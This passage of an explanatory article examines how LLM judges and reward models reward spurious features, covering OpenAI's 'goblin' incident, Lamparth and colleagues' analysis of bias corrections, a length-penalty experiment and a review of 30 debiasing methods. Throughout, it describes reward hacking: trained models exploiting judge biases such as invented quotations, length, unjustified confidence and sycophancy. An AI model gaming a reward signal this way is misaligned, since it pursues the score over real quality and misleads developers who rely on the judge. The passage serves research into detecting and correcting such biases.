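| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The features predicted the expert ratings better than the judge's own score did in seven of the eight cases, although the two gains on relevance could be due to chance. The regression on the features had an advantage because it was trained on expert ratings. When Haldar and colleagues also fitted the judges' own outputs to expert ratings, agreement improved but was still lower than with the features.

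Fluency shows why a gap like this doesn't identify a bias. The prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and all of SummEval's summaries are in lower case, so the judges may have lowered their scores for something the experts ignored. Lower case would then be a spurious feature under the experts' criterion, but perhaps a relevant one under the prompt's. The measure also penalizes a judge for being consistently harsher than the experts, so the negative values don't mean that the judges ranked fluent summaries below clumsy ones.

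The internal features may not be measures of quality either. Public descriptions of Gemma's features mention numbers and code, not summaries. The same 16 summarization systems wrote both the training and test summaries, and differences between systems account for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings. The regression could therefore have learned partly to recognize the better systems. Haldar and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the features chosen for one criterion predicted it better than features pooled from all four criteria. They also acknowledge that they did not change any features to test whether the judges use them when choosing a score.

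## Features that appear only when a model is optimized against the judge

A judge can pass an audit on existing answers but still reward spurious features that emerge when a developer trains a model on the judge's scores. The model learns to repeat whatever scores well, including habits that were very rare in the answers the auditor tested.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* describe an example in which a reward signal meant for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favored metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Nerdy wrote 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other personalities. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5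 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, and goblins became more common again.

### Audit answers and trained answers

Researchers call the model in training a policy. The answers it writes once trained make up the policy-induced distribution, which can differ greatly from the audit distribution, the answers used to test the judge.

Suppose a judge gives 3 extra points for an invented quotation, and 1 in 500 existing answers contains one. Across all the answers, the quotations raise the average score by only 0.006 points. Now a developer trains the model that wrote those answers. Training usually rewards a high score and penalizes distance from the starting model, and its ideal result is

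new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.5, the 3 extra points multiply the odds of a quotation by e⁶, or about 403. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the share with an invented quotation rises from 0.2% to 45%.

A judge's error rate can change in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of judges that check each answer against a list of criteria. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts. During training with a weak judge, the model newly earned credit for some criteria, and the share of these that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%, as Lamparth and colleagues note. A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The panel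 can also be wrong, so these shares are estimates.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk, makes the general point that a correlation between a stand-in metric and the real target does not show whether raising the metric further will keep improving the target.

### Removing one feature from the score

Lamparth and colleagues study what happens when a developer finds a bias and corrects for it. They first measure how much the score depends on each feature, using a regression on the audit answers:

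score = g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + … + remainder

Here φ₁, φ₂ and so on are features such as length and confidence. The coefficients g are the judge's linear reliance on them. The simplest correction subtracts one term:

corrected score = score − g₁φ₁

On the audit answers, the corrected score does not rely on φ₁ at all and relies on everything else as much as before. This follows from the algebra, so those answers cannot be used to test whether the correction works.

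The coefficient may be wrong for answers unlike those in the audit. Suppose a judge gives 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing for further words. If all the audit answers have 100 to 300 words, the regression estimates 1 point per 100 words, and the correction removes the effect of length completely. But if the trained model writes answers of 300 to 500 words, the correction creates a bias against length, lowering the score by 1 point for each additional 100 words.

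### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a model trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They measure the change in average true reward, ΔJ, and the change in the average of each other spurious feature, Δ_j.

| Other spurious features | True reward rises | True reward stays the same | True reward falls |
|---|---|---|---|
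| None changes | Success | No effect | Overcorrection |
| At least one changes | Contaminated success | Neutral substitution | Harmful substitution |

In a contaminated success, removing the first bias does more good than the change in another feature does harm. Bias substitution has no net benefit. For example, a developer might remove a bonus for length and get a model that writes shorter answers with unjustified confidence.

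Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large or because the feature carries real information about quality, as length sometimes does. Developers can distinguish these causes by trying partial corrections, such as subtracting half the length term. If a partial correction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction helps, the feature was probably useful.

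### Why no audit score can separate them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of these. It holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every audit answer.

The proof changes only the starting model and holds fixed everything the auditor can measure. For example, suppose answers have three features: length, confidence and correctness. The true reward is correctness alone, while the judge's score is the sum of all three. The features are uncorrelated in the audit answers, and the correction subtracts length from the judge's score.

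The starting model's answers may combine the features differently. If its longer answers tend to be more correct, rewarding length also raises correctness, and removing the reward for length lowers it again. When the features follow a normal distribution, the changes are

change in average confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in average correctness = −Cov(length, correctness) / β

where the covariances describe the starting model's answers. Each feature has a variance of 1, so the covariances are also correlations. The table shows four starting models with β = 1.

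| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The judge, the correction and the audit answers are identical in all four rows, so every audit score is identical too.

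Confidence falls in the second and third rows, although "substitution" suggests that the model exploits it more. The definition counts a change in either direction, and the proof doesn't depend on the direction. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 would make confidence rise by the same amount without changing the outcomes.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't make audits worthless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying accuracy and optimized models against them. Accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the results of training. Audits can therefore help predict the results of optimization, but two reward models with similar accuracy may still produce quite different results.

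If the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, an auditor can estimate what training would produce by weighting each answer by exp(score / β). This works poorly for rare features. If one in 500 answers contains an invented quotation, more than a third of 500-answer samples would contain none, and the estimate would miss the problem. In a sample with exactly one, that answer would get 45% of the total weight.

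### What an auditor needs instead

According to a second theorem, answers from the two trained models are enough to identify the outcome. This nearly restates the definitions, since an auditor who measures ΔJ and every Δ_j can look up the outcome in the table. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure.

The auditor must already have a list of the features that count as spurious and a way to measure true reward on new answers, because training can't supply either. The list depends on the criterion and on evidence that each feature leaves quality unchanged (the theorem itself uses the associational definition). The true reward has to come from trusted labels.

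Lamparth and colleagues recommend selecting the best of n answers with the corrected score, or doing a short training run, with at least two starting models from different lineages. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

They also recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction. Halving every score doesn't change the rankings, but it weakens the effect of training. In the example with invented quotations, it would reduce their final share from 45% to about 4%. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore appear to remove a bias when it has only weakened the training.

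### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested their idea by training Llama 3.2 3B on scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the same one in which the automated search by Wang and colleagues found a taste for triple spaces. At each step the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

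With λ = 8, every 100 tokens cost 8 points. There were four runs of 600 steps for each value of λ.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
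| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the model also got far more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the lower AUC shows. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence roughly unchanged, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. The size of the damage is less certain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

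The evidence that the model exploited confidence in place of length is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to score it lower, so a length penalty adds to the incentive to drop hedges. However, they did not test whether the trained model's scores depended more on confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points at λ = 0 and by 43 at λ = 8, but 15 of the 19 added points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The same result would have counted as overcorrection if confidence had not been on the list of spurious features.

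Sycophancy did not clearly change. After a user questioned a correct answer, the model switched to a wrong one 58% of the time at λ = 0 and 60% at λ = 8. A separate analysis of 14,375 answers to personal dilemmas gave some reason to expect an increase, because answers that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. But endorsing someone's behavior is a different kind of sycophancy from switching answers under pressure, and training that changes one of two correlated features may not change the other.

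### A correction that passed its own test

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested a published correction for length, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024). For each answer, this method fits a regression of reward on length, giving more weight to answers of similar length. It repeats the fit with less weight on outliers, then subtracts the predicted reward from the answer's original reward. The method assumes that true quality doesn't depend on length.

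The re-test depends on the difference between the pooled and within-prompt correlations of reward with length. The pooled correlation is calculated across all answers to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt's answers, then averaged over prompts. Best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation affects its choices.

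Suppose a judge gives 2 points each to a 100-word and a 200-word answer to a simple question, and 4 points each to a 300-word and a 400-word answer to a harder question. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero. The longer answer to each question now scores 0.8 points less than the shorter one, so best-of-n would always choose the shorter answer.

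Something similar happened with real reward models. Five of them each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt, with and without the correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while that of the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | Within-prompt correlation, after | Win rate against uncorrected choices | Math accuracy, before and after |
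|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3%, 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8%, 66.2% |

The correction switched the three Skywork models from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. But on the math problems, it left all five models favoring longer answers, four of them more strongly than before. A pooled correlation near zero therefore did not predict how a corrected model would choose between answers to the same prompt.

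The effects on quality were small and mixed. The corrected choices did significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two, and every win rate was within 2 points of 50%. These win rates are length-controlled but can still shift with answer length. The original study also reported clear gains from training on corrected scores, so the re-test is better evidence against the pooled check than against the method.

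The re-test also included the method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a length direction from the reward model's hidden state. On AlpacaEval, this method moved the within-prompt correlation toward zero for all five models and improved the choices of four, with win rates from 51.5% to 54.4%. The win rate for the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, was 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, so an independent comparison of the two corrections would be useful.

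### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from reward models or preference training. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Twelve others reported better answers after training or selection but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on true reward.

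None of the 30 reported the evidence needed to establish a clean success, and none measured confidence in the trained model's answers. Many of the methods may still work well, and a developer who cares only about better answers might accept a contaminated success.

### Unlisted features and unused biases

Even a test on trained models covers only the features on its list. Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy would not have caught the goblins. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a passed test can show only that no substitution occurred among the measured features. Their test also compares averages, so it would miss a feature that became more common in answers to medical questions and less common, by the same amount, in answers to legal ones.

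Conversely, an audit may find biases that training never exploits. Training can reinforce a feature only if the model produces it. Each run in the length-penalty experiment involved about 2,400 answers. If the starting model wrote triple spaces once in 100,000 answers, most runs would never produce an example to reward, however highly the judge scored them. A longer run, or a starting model that wrote triple spaces more often, could change that.

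One way to find out which biases a model will exploit is to plant a known bias in a judge and train the model on that judge's scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for such experiments and an automated method for detecting exploitation from the answers a model writes during training.
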